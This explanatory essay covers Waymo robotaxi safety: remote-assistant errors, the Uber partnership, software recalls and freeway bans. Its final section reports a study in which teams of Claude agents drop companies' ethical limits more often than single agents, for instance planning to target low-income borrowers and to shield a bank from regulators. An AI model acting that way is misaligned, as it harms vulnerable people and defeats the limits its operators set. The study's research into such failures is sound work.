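Markey's staff ask whether the assistant held an American licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. Neither explanation seems likely. The assistant was in Michigan, where the shorter of Waymo's two delay figures, 150 milliseconds, applies. A delay that short would hardly have hidden the stop arms, which were still out when the car moved off.

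The question may have been part of the problem, because it combines two. A "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The assistant may also have had a poor view, misread the video or pressed the wrong button. Waymo measures its assistants on correctness and on how long they take over each request. It describes checking quality on a sample, but speed is easy to measure for every answer, so an assistant could feel pressure to hurry. Nothing published shows that this happened in Austin. The design of the question and the car's response to it remain unexplained, which makes it easy to blame the assistant.

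Waymo's assurance that a car can reject bad advice is also hard to apply here. Suppose the software calculates a 70% chance that a bus's signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.70 × 0.01) / (0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.99) ≈ 0.02.

Software that trusts the assistant this much would treat the bus as almost certainly inactive. If the software had been 99% sure the bus was active, the same "No" would have lowered that estimate only to 50%, and the car should have stayed where it was. Waymo has not said how its software combines an answer with its own estimate, or how sure the software was that morning.

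The formula also assumes that the assistant and the software make mistakes independently. Both rely on the car's cameras, so glare or a passing truck could mislead them together. In that case the assistant's answer is weaker evidence than the 99% suggests.

### Whether cars should ask less often

More staff would have shortened the delays in San Francisco, but would not have corrected the harmful answer in Austin, which was wrong rather than late. Waymo's changes after the power cut mainly address the number of requests. By the end of January the company had an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals, so that staff can act sooner. It also had a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars less reason to ask about each dark signal. San Francisco's supervisors also asked for a workforce that can expand in an emergency, but Waymo declined to say when it would increase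 its capacity.

If cars ask for help less often, assistants are free to help the cars that can't proceed without them, and the fleet depends less on a wireless network that a future disaster may disable. Assistants also have fewer chances to give a wrong answer to a car that is already doing the right thing. Waymo's cars crossed thousands of dark signals that day, which suggests that many of the confirmations were unnecessary.

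But unnecessary confirmations are hard to pick out in advance. If the software alone would misjudge 1 in 1,000 dark junctions, and an assistant would catch nine out of ten of those mistakes, confirming all of 7,000 crossings would prevent about six mistakes and take 58 hours of assistants' time. That is a lot of work unless one of the mistakes would have led to a serious crash. Asking only about the tenth of crossings where the software is least confident would take about six hours and might catch most of the same mistakes, provided low confidence is a good guide to its errors. It would not have been a good guide in Tempe, where Uber's software at times forecast no risk at all.

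Marking a blacked-out region seems better than setting the software to ask for help less often, because the mark gives the car new evidence that a dark signal has no power. But the mark can be wrong, and one mistake would affect every car in the region. Waymo found during the power cut that the electricity company's estimates for restoring service were too optimistic. A mark for power cuts also doesn't help with other emergencies that affect many cars together. Koopman, quoted in the Insurance Journal article, argued that after a failure like this one, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

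Waiting also causes more trouble at a dark junction, where a stopped car obstructs other traffic and the jam grows every minute. Waiting for a school bus usually takes a minute or so, while passing it may put a child in danger. Waymo could therefore require much stronger evidence to pass a bus than to wait, for example by having a second assistant confirm any "No" before the car moves. This would double the work for those questions, which are probably a small share of the total but come mostly on weekday mornings and afternoons, when every school bus in a city is out at once.

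## When another company runs part of the service

When the Waymo car in Austin sent a question about the school bus, Waymo's own staff answered it. But in Austin and Atlanta, riders can book Waymo's cars only through Uber's app, and Uber decides which rider each car picks up. Several of the service's interfaces therefore connect two companies that compete for riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

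### Who does what in Austin and Atlanta

Uber and Waymo announced the arrangement in September 2024. Uber would manage and dispatch the cars and handle cleaning, repairs and depots. Waymo would run the automated driving system, roadside assistance and some rider support. A third company, Avomo, does much of the depot work. The newsletter AV Fleet Tech describes Avomo as a Spanish fleet manager that charges, cleans and maintains the cars. A later issue reports that the company has more than 200 staff for about 400 vehicles in the two cities.

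The table adds details from Quartz (2026) and from two pages for riders, Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now* and a similar page by Waymo.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Driving, remote assistance, roadside assistance | Waymo |
| Fares and dispatch | Uber |
| Charging, cleaning, repairs | Uber, with Avomo |
| Unlocking the car, lost property | Uber, through its app |
| Help during a ride | Uber through its app, Waymo through the car's screen |
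| Choosing where empty cars wait and how they get there | Unclear from the announcement |

Uber may offer a Waymo car, at the same fare, to a rider who requests an ordinary ride. If the rider declines, a human driver comes instead, according to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026). Because the fare is the same, Uber can't lower it to fill idle robotaxis, or raise it when few are free, without also changing it for rides with human drivers.

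The two companies also have different data. In its privacy policy, Waymo (2026) says it may receive data from outside booking platforms, including a rider identifier, an email address, the pickup and drop-off points, ratings and support queries. The policy doesn't name Uber, so the exact exchange may differ. Uber (2026) collects riders' payment details and search history, and both companies say they collect video from inside the cars. Uber also has records of every trip its human drivers make, which should help it forecast demand, while Waymo has the recordings from the cars' sensors. Privacy policies cover only personal data, so they don't show whether Uber's dispatch software receives data on how much charge a Waymo car has left or whether other cars are already trying to turn round in the same street.

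### Empty cars on Battleview Drive

In spring 2026, people living on Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in northwest Atlanta, noticed empty Waymo cars driving in, turning round and leaving. They told WSB-TV that the cars had first appeared about two months earlier but had been coming in large groups only for the last couple of weeks. One neighbour estimated that 50 cars had come through between six and seven the previous morning, and other outlets repeated that figure. The residents' videos show more than a dozen cars, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*. When WSB-TV's reporter visited in mid-morning, there was one Waymo car, with a person in the driver's seat.

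One resident put a child-shaped warning sign in the road. It kept the cars out of the turning circle, and at one point eight of them were stuck trying to find another way to turn.

Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait in busy areas to respond quickly to demand. On 15 May, Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026) quoted the company as saying it had "already worked with our fleet partner to address this routing behavior". WSB-TV's version of the statement does not mention the fleet partner. Waymo did not explain what the routing behaviour was or how many cars it had affected.

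"Routing" could refer to several decisions here. Some component sent empty cars to that part of the city, and some component chose a path along Battleview Drive. The automated driving system then repeatedly accepted a dead end as a normal road. Under the 2024 division of work, Uber probably chose the area and Waymo certainly did the driving, but either company could have chosen the streets. No single trip would have bothered anyone. A limit on the number of empty cars per street per hour would have caught the problem, but such a limit is easy to overlook when one company counts cars by district and the other drives each car individually.

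On 24 July the Financial Times reported that Waymo was considering leaving the partnership. Vimal's account of that report, *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (2026), cites unnamed sources who held Uber responsible for routing the cars in the cul-de-sac. Mandayam and Rooprai, writing for Reuters, note that the agency could not verify the report. The claim about routing is consistent with Waymo's mention of a fleet partner, but people close to Waymo would have an interest in making it, and the Uber reply that Vimal quotes doesn't address the cul-de-sac. Waymo's software drove the cars there even if Uber's software chose the destination.

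Residents had complained to Waymo, whose name is on the cars, and said they got no answer. If the Financial Times' sources are right, Waymo could not correct the fault without the other company's help.

The cul-de-sac was one of several complaints. Waymo also thought the cars were not clean enough. Uber objected that Waymo had supplied too few cars and had withdrawn them suddenly in bad weather. It also said the partnership had "unsustainable financial terms".

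### How the arrangement is ending

Phoenix was the first city where Waymo and Uber ended their partnership. It was also the only place where Waymo offered rides through both its own app and Uber's, as Popa (2026) notes in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*. The rides on Uber stopped in May 2026, but the companies didn't confirm this until late June. Uber called Phoenix an "intentionally limited deployment" of just over a dozen cars, and Waymo called it a productive pilot, according to Transport Topics' *Uber, Waymo end Phoenix robotaxi pilot on Uber app*. Quartz reports that Uber said the rides ended because the contract had reached its end date. Waymo moved the cars into its own Phoenix fleet, and Uber said it would bring in a different robotaxi company.

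Waymo has also given notice that it will open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, the earliest date the contract allows. Uber said that Waymo's existing fleet would stay on its app until at least May 2028, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. From January, Uber will be free to offer other companies' robotaxis in both cities. Waymo plans to run its app alongside Uber's at first, but Vimal reports that it has not ruled out separating completely.

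Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, explained the decision in a Bloomberg interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). She called booking through a partner "a little bit of a crapshoot", because riders couldn't know whether they would get a Waymo, and said the company wanted its own relationship with them. Uber denies opposing self-driving cars or trying to slow them down, and argues that networks mixing robotaxis with human drivers bring the technology to the public sooner. Waymo's reasons are mostly commercial, so the trouble in Atlanta may have strained the partnership without doing much to end it.

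### Why a contract could not settle it

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published the standard economic theory of such disputes in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. The theory starts from the fact that contracts are incomplete, because nobody can list every event in advance and some things that both companies can see, such as careless work, are hard to prove to a court. When the contract doesn't cover an event, the owner of each asset decides how to use it. Economists call this right residual control, and in this theory owning an asset means having that right.

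After the complaints from Battleview Drive, the companies could easily have written a clause against sending more than five empty cars an hour down a dead-end street. To write it earlier, someone would have had to foresee the problem, along with similar ones at hospital entrances, funerals and school gates. A general promise not to cause a nuisance would cover all of these, but a court might then have to decide whether a dozen quiet electric cars are a nuisance.

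Bad weather creates another problem, because a penalty for withdrawing cars would give Waymo a reason to keep driving in conditions that its engineers consider doubtful. A contract can easily state how many hours the cars must be available, and a court can check it. But if Waymo had to pay Uber $20 for every hour that it withdrew a car, keeping 400 cars off the road during a six-hour storm would cost it $48,000. It is probably better to let Waymo decide and accept that Uber will sometimes lose rides at short notice. Little is publicly known about how the actual contract handles either problem.

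Grossman, Hart and Moore were mainly interested in how incomplete contracts affect what companies do before any dispute arises. Suppose Uber could spend $4 million adapting its dispatch software to Waymo's cars, to account for dead ends and battery charge, and this would bring the two companies an extra $6 million between them. They can't describe the work precisely enough to include payment for it in their contract, so they have to bargain over the $6 million after Uber has done it. If the new software is useless with anyone else's cars and the two bargain as equals, Uber gets $3 million and has lost $1 million. Uber can foresee this, so it leaves the software as it is, and the companies together miss a gain of $2 million.

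A single company that owned both the cars and the dispatch software would keep the whole $6 million, so it would do the work. But a merger weakens the incentive of the side that is bought. If Waymo bought Uber's dispatch business, the people who ran it would need Waymo's permission to use their own improvements, so they would have less reason to make any. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose efforts matter more. Hart and Moore add that assets should have one owner if they are useless without each other, and separate owners if they work equally well apart.

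By this rule, the same company should own the driving system and the remote assistance service, because neither is worth much without the other. Any company can own a depot that washes and charges all makes of car. Dispatch is harder to place, because Uber's software also serves human drivers and would still be useful without Waymo, but the parts that deal with batteries and dead ends would be worth little until Uber found another robotaxi company. Waymo's choices are close to fitting the theory. It wants its own app, but it hires outside fleet managers even in cities where it already has one, such as the car-rental company Avis in Dallas. It may simply find this the quickest way to expand.

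Some economists dispute the starting point. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that companies able to predict their possible gains and losses could in principle write a contract that works without describing the events behind them. Those predictions are hard to make in an industry this new. A more practical objection is that companies fix many problems without consulting the contract, because each wants the other's future business. If Waymo's statement is accurate, it and its partner had dealt with the cul-de-sac by mid-May. This goodwill is likely to weaken as January 2028 approaches.

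Common ownership also doesn't prevent mistakes that nobody foresees. Waymo runs its own app in San Francisco, and dozens of its cars still got stuck there on 4 July. But a sole owner can compare dispatch and driving records without asking a partner, and can change either program the same day. In a partnership, the contract can provide some of this speed by specifying who makes urgent decisions. For instance, it could let Waymo close any street to its empty cars immediately and leave disputes about lost earnings until afterwards.

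### The case for separate companies

Robotaxi companies are good at building driving software, but that skill has little to do with washing cars or finding customers. A specialist can use what it learns from one client to serve others, and spread the cost of its equipment across them. Uber, for example, already had riders in Austin and Atlanta before the first Waymo car arrived.

Its human drivers are useful too. Suppose a city needs 60 cars for most of the day and 100 for two hours in the evening. A company that relies only on robotaxis must either buy 40 more cars that work two hours a day or turn riders away. On a mixed network, 60 robotaxis can stay busy while human drivers cover the rest. A mixed network also helps a small fleet avoid long pickups, which reduce the number of trips it can make. Waymo's page for riders says the service gives priority to requests close to an available Waymo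 car, which leaves the distant ones to human drivers. Riders therefore can't be sure of getting a Waymo car, which is the uncertainty Mawakana called a crapshoot. This arrangement becomes less useful to Waymo as its fleet grows.

A partner can also act as a check. Uber requires every self-driving car on its network to meet its safety guidelines. Vimal reports that Uber contacted Waymo in December 2025, after Waymo cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. A company that runs everything itself has no partner with trip records and a financial reason to ask about such incidents. But Uber got in touch only after the incidents, and another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin the following month. Uber also had little leverage, because human drivers were its only alternative to Waymo's robotaxis there.

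That should change in 2028, when Uber can put a second company's cars on the same streets, compare the two and send more riders to the better one. By then Uber will also be competing directly with Waymo in both cities, which will give it a motive to exaggerate Waymo's faults.

Companies can also choose an arrangement between a contract and a merger, such as a shareholding. Uber sold its own self-driving unit, which had built the Tempe test car, to Aurora in 2020. In London, it is working with Wayve, which supplies the driving software, while Waymo runs more of its service itself. Nachez points out that Uber and Wayve are also linked by shareholdings of undisclosed size. A stake in Wayve gives Uber part of the profit if Wayve's software improves, so Uber has more reason to adapt its dispatch to that software. But unless the stake comes with control, Wayve still decides what its software does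 in situations the contract doesn't cover.

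## Updating components, and deciding when the fleet must stop

A company that owns all its software can change any part of it the same day. But each change can cause new failures, because other components may depend on behaviour that the change removes.

### Why a better component can make the whole worse

Suppose perception gives every detection a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a real obstacle, and planning brakes for anything above 0.4. Engineers then train a new detector. It ranks detections better, so real obstacles and false alarms overlap less, but its scores are lower overall. On a test set with 100 real obstacles, the results might look like this:

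| Detector | Braking threshold | Real obstacles that cause braking | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.4 | 90 | 20 |
| New | 0.4 | 80 | 5 |
| New | 0.3 | 95 | 20 |

With the threshold at 0.3, the new detector catches five more obstacles than the old one for the same number of false alarms. But if the company installs it and leaves the threshold at 0.4, the car misses 20 obstacles instead of 10. The perception engineers could truthfully report that the detector had improved, even though the car had become more dangerous.

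Sculley and colleagues at Google described this problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They called it entanglement and summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". They warned that a threshold set by hand may stop being right when someone retrains the model behind it, which closely matches the example. They also warned about software that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's engineers. For instance, the program that decides when a car needs remote assistance might send a question about any object with a score below 0.5. The new detector's lower scores would then produce more questions, and retuning the planner would not reduce them.

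Retuning is not always enough even for the planner. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu et al., 2021) showed that improving one model can make a system worse even after engineers retrain the models that use its output. The paper found this effect in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. It can happen when the improved model makes fewer errors in total but more of the errors that matter to the next component. A detector might become much more accurate on distant trucks but slightly less accurate on pedestrians at the kerb, and no change to the planner can correct that loss of accuracy.

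*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) similarly found that the prediction programs that forecast recorded traffic most accurately did not always lead to the best driving. Recorded drivers can't react to what the car does, as other drivers do on the road, and a more accurate program may be slower, leaving less time to plan.

Waymo's school bus recall is a real case of entanglement. Waymo's software includes features that stop a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. Using the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. This account comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety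 Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo presumably expected the new method to predict better on average, though the report doesn't give its accuracy. The older features had caused no such trouble until the predictions changed.

### How an update reaches the fleet

Developers usually run a new version in simulation first, then in cars with a trained person behind the wheel, then in a small part of the driverless fleet, and finally in all of it. Simulation puts nobody at risk but covers only the situations that engineers include. The school bus report doesn't explain why Waymo's tests missed the fault. A simulated bus that stood still with its lights flashing might not have triggered it, because the fault occurred only if the car also calculated that it was blocking the bus.

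A staged rollout limits the damage from a fault that testing missed, but it detects common faults much better than rare ones. In October 2025 Waymo's driverless fleet was covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. Waymo connected 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks to the school bus fault, or roughly 0.86 per million miles. If a company tried the faulty version on 5% of such a fleet for two weeks, the cars would drive 200,000 miles, and the chance of getting no citation at all would be

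e^(−0.86 × 0.2) ≈ 84%.

The true chance of missing the fault would be somewhat lower, because most violations probably don't lead to a citation, and engineers can find some of these in the cars' recordings. Waymo found its first known case this way on 22 September, when most of the fleet was already running the new version.

Staging also delays repairs. Waymo installed its school bus fix gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 12 citations came on the 14th. A company that rushes a fix to every car risks spreading a second fault, so whether to stage the fix depends on how dangerous the known fault is. If the fault could kill a child, it may be better to keep cars away from the hazard until they have the fix.

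Before approving a release, a company can also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides a broad claim, such as that the company's cars stop for school buses, into narrower ones. These might be that perception detects the flashing lights in time, that planning keeps the car still until they go off, and that the car can do both in rain and low sun. An update to prediction could undermine the claim about planning even if the planning software hasn't changed, so engineers have to work out which parts of the argument relied on the old prediction software.

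UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, lists what such an argument should cover. Koopman led the drafting. The standard calls for an independent assessment and for measurements on the road that show whether each claim still holds. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company that follows it must still decide, for example, how often its cars can pass a stopped school bus before the risk is unacceptable.

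Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favaro and colleagues, 2023) divides hazards into those that come from the car's hardware and software architecture, its driving behaviour, and the running of the service. The aim is an "absence of unreasonable risk". A 2025 follow-up, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, proposes criteria for approving a release and discusses who should make the decision. Dividing hazards this way makes it harder to overlook a whole category, but the company that wants to release the software still judges which risks are unreasonable.

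### Who can stop the cars

According to Waymo's recall reports, its Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive and order urgent software changes, while its Safety Board decides whether to file a recall.

A recall often comes after the repair. Waymo finished installing the school bus fix on 17 November, two weeks before the Safety Board decided on a recall and more than three weeks before the company filed it. Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) says the recall removed 3,067 robotaxis from the road, but the recall report describes only a software update.

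Changing the operating limits protects people sooner than a permanent fix, because a company can do it before anyone understands the fault. According to NHTSA, Waymo responded to problems with flooded roads by tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix. It says every affected car had the interim change by 20 April 2026. The company loses money on rides it can't offer under tighter limits.

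### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo restricted its freeway driving three times because its cars had driven into closed lanes. The dates below up to June come mostly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and most later dates come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

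| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter freeway construction zones |
| From 20 April | The Field Safety Committee reviews these events and restricts freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee suspends freeway driving |
| 8 June | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
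| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 9 November | Three cars enter closed freeway lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo announces a national pause |
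| 19 November | Waymo files another recall for closed lanes |

American Bazaar (2026) reports that Waymo suspended all freeway driving in May, the day after the seven cars entered the construction area. The company did not yet know the cause, and the committee set the restriction to last until engineers had found and dealt with it.

The cars had driven between the cones marking the closure. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better sensors would not correct wrong priorities, which depend on how the software weighs hazards. The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

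Waymo began to return to freeways nine days after it started installing the update. Hubbard dates the end of the pause to late July, so the return in California was probably slower. Nine days on the road could not have shown that the fix worked. If the rate before the fix was the same as in autumn, eight incidents in 37 days, a company would need about 20 weeks without an incident to be 95% sure it had cut the rate to a tenth, assuming the same amount of freeway driving. Most of the evidence for the June fix must have come from simulation and other tests. Supervised cars that visit one closure after another could collect road evidence much faster than an ordinary fleet, which seldom encounters closures.

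In May, Waymo ordered an immediate pause after incidents involving seven cars in one day. But it responded to the eight autumn incidents, which were spread over more than five weeks, with a software update on 6 November. The update was supposed to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

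A stopping rule set in advance would have helped here. Suppose a company can accept one closed-lane incident every five weeks. If the true rate is that low, four or more incidents in five weeks will happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the fourth should trigger a pause. Cars that enter the same closure together should count as one incident, because their failures have a common cause. Waymo has not published such a rule, so it isn't clear whether the October incidents were below its limit or it had no limit.

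The sources don't fully agree on the last incidents. California dates an entry by three cars to 5 November, and Waymo's recall dates one to 9 November. These may be the same event, in which case one date is wrong and the entry might have happened before the update. Otherwise, the cars failed again three days after the update.

On 6 November, according to Potter's chronology, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police cars in a traffic break zigzag slowly across every lane with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. They usually do this so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. A car that gets past could reach people who believe the road is empty.

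California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department called the episodes "recurring", while Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. The department's description seems more accurate, since Waymo had already filed a recall for the same kind of failure in June. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that before returning, the company must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban covers driverless testing as well as the public service, but Waymo can still collect evidence with trained staff behind the wheel.

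The department has no authority outside California, but Waymo also paused freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles as the five areas where Waymo had used freeways. Pausing in all five was the consistent choice, because a fault in shared software doesn't depend on which state the car is in.

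The November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while June's covered 3,871, all fifth-generation. The closed-lane fix was still unfinished on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo filed a separate recall over a collision that happened after one of its cars followed a traffic officer's directions and something briefly blocked the officer from view. The cars had received the update for that problem by 6 November, almost two weeks before the filing.

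### School buses and the request to suspend service

Waymo's cars stayed on the road throughout the school bus problem. The Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent fix on 30 October 2025, more than five weeks after the first known case, and began studying how much risk the behaviour added. The recall report mentions no restriction on driving near schools.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused because it believed the November update had already made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. By then, according to The Robot Report, the district had counted five incidents that happened after Waymo told it that software updates would solve the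 problem.

Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had it yet, and the incidents don't prove that it had failed. That can't explain the January violations. On 12 January a car passed a bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer, and the NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

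In November 2026 the road-safety regulator opened a review of whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which reports 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The regulator keeps the total confidential, and the review is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, a claim Bot Mutiny could not check (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

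The update stopped the software from giving clearing the road priority over staying put, which had been one reason for passing a bus. It could work as intended and still not prevent a violation caused by a remote assistant's wrong answer. Waymo could have required evidence about the outcome, such as several months of school days with no passed buses, before treating the problem as solved. Koopman asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company announces a fix.

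Waymo stopped using freeways in May, which makes its refusal to suspend service at school hours in Austin harder to understand. Cost may be part of the reason. Many trips can avoid freeways by taking longer routes, but a suspension at school hours would remove cars from the morning rush. The recall reports also suggest the company used different standards. Before deciding on the school bus recall, the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass buses. The construction-zone report contains no such comparison. A company that accepts any violation human drivers commit more often will seldom have a reason to stop its fleet.

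### Average safety and known violations

Waymo's strongest argument for keeping its fleet running is its crash record. Potter reports that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's researchers counted the crashes of driverless Waymo cars that the company had to report to the regulator, whether or not the car was at fault, and divided them by the number of driverless miles. They calculated the human rate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same areas, adjusting for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes per mile with a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer in which a pedestrian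 was hurt.

The method is sound for the question it addresses, and the adjustments alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the 2025 comparison covered surface streets, so it was not evidence about freeway construction zones. A crash rate also leaves out violations in which nobody was hurt, such as the 12 school bus citations and the closed-lane incidents, none of which involved a collision.

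The software behind the average also keeps changing. Koopman argued that if the school bus failures were new in autumn 2025, Waymo had driven its earlier miles with different software, and those miles had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses. The recall report confirms that the failures were new. Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July, a month before it released the version that caused them.

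Koopman also argues that a human driver who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. He suggests a points system for robotaxis, under which repeated violations would force a company to stop operating, or to stop driving in the conditions where the violations occur. Comparing a fleet with one driver is not quite fair, because hundreds of cars will meet far more buses than one person does. A fairer measure is the share of encounters that end in a violation. Nineteen violations would be about 1 in 100 if the cars had met 2,000 stopped buses, and about 1 in 1,000 if they had met 20,000. By Koopman's rough calculation, Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people on this measure. Waymo says they are better, but there are no public counts of encounters to settle the question.

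A reader of Koopman's article objected that nearly everyone breaks traffic rules every day, and asked whether a few rare weaknesses are worth accepting if robotaxis prevent many deaths and injuries overall. The objection is serious because taking safer cars off the road can lead to more injuries. Suppose 200 robotaxis each drive 30 miles during school-run hours each day, human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and the robotaxis have 82% fewer. If people drove those 6,000 miles instead, there would be about 0.02 extra injury crashes a day, or one every ten school weeks. Most would probably be minor, but during a year-long suspension they could injure several people, all to prevent an accident that might never have happened.

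The calculation assumes that the cars either keep driving as before or stop. Koopman points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used online bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. Either measure would have cost the company money, but the cars could have kept driving most of the same miles, so their good average is not a reason to reject either one.

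## Teams of language-model agents that share a business goal

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, decides what to do next, for example editing a file, searching the web or sending a message. A company can write the reason for a rule into the agent's instructions, and the agent can often apply it to cases the instructions don't list. Waymo's prediction software can't use a written explanation of why a stopped school bus matters.

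Agents on a team also send each other messages in ordinary language. A message can include a doubt or an objection that no engineer planned for, unlike the fixed fields of most robotaxi interfaces. But the sender chooses what to include, and the receiver can ignore any of it. Omissions are also harder to notice than in a fixed format. An engineer can read the format and see that it has no field for a pedestrian's earlier positions, but when one agent omits a limit from another's instructions, nothing in the message shows that the limit is missing.

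In experiments with several of Anthropic's models, teams of agents often respected a company's limits less well than a single agent did, even though it seems reasonable to expect well-behaved agents to do at least as well in a team as alone. Agents that can tell each other anything should also suffer less from the differences in information that team theory describes.

### One agent and a team of the same model

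*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and their main results are for its model Claude Opus 4.1.

Ten of the tasks were set in an imaginary consultancy, and each began with a client's request based on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities, who refinance frequently and pay late fees. The agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern. They emailed each other in rounds while a communications director wrote the proposal. The single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to simulate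 the discussion before writing the proposal.

The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among coders who approved each other's code. One was to write a program that would recommend 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was to write a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

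Every result received a business score and an ethics score. Language models graded each of the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 on both. The business criteria came from consulting competitions, and the ethics criteria came from Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The software scores came from running the programs and counting views, costs, false articles and missed sepsis cases.

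On average, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy, the teams' ethics scores were 2.92 points lower. Single agents refused more requests, and a refusal gets a nearly perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points with all refusals removed. In response to the bank's request, for example, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested fairer loans and financial education. It scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team proposed finding customers through postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, and added a plan for documents to defend the bank against regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

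Language-model graders may reward cautious wording, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, whatever its tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The model graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. The individual human ratings are noisy because only one person rated each proposal and none of the raters was an ethics expert, but the average gap is much too large to be due to chance.

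The higher business scores are weaker evidence that teams are better at business. A proposal loses points under the consultancy criteria if it replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one, so the same decision can lower the business score and raise the ethics score. In the news task, more views usually meant more false articles. The teams may have been no more skilled than the single agents, but more willing to give up ethics for profit.

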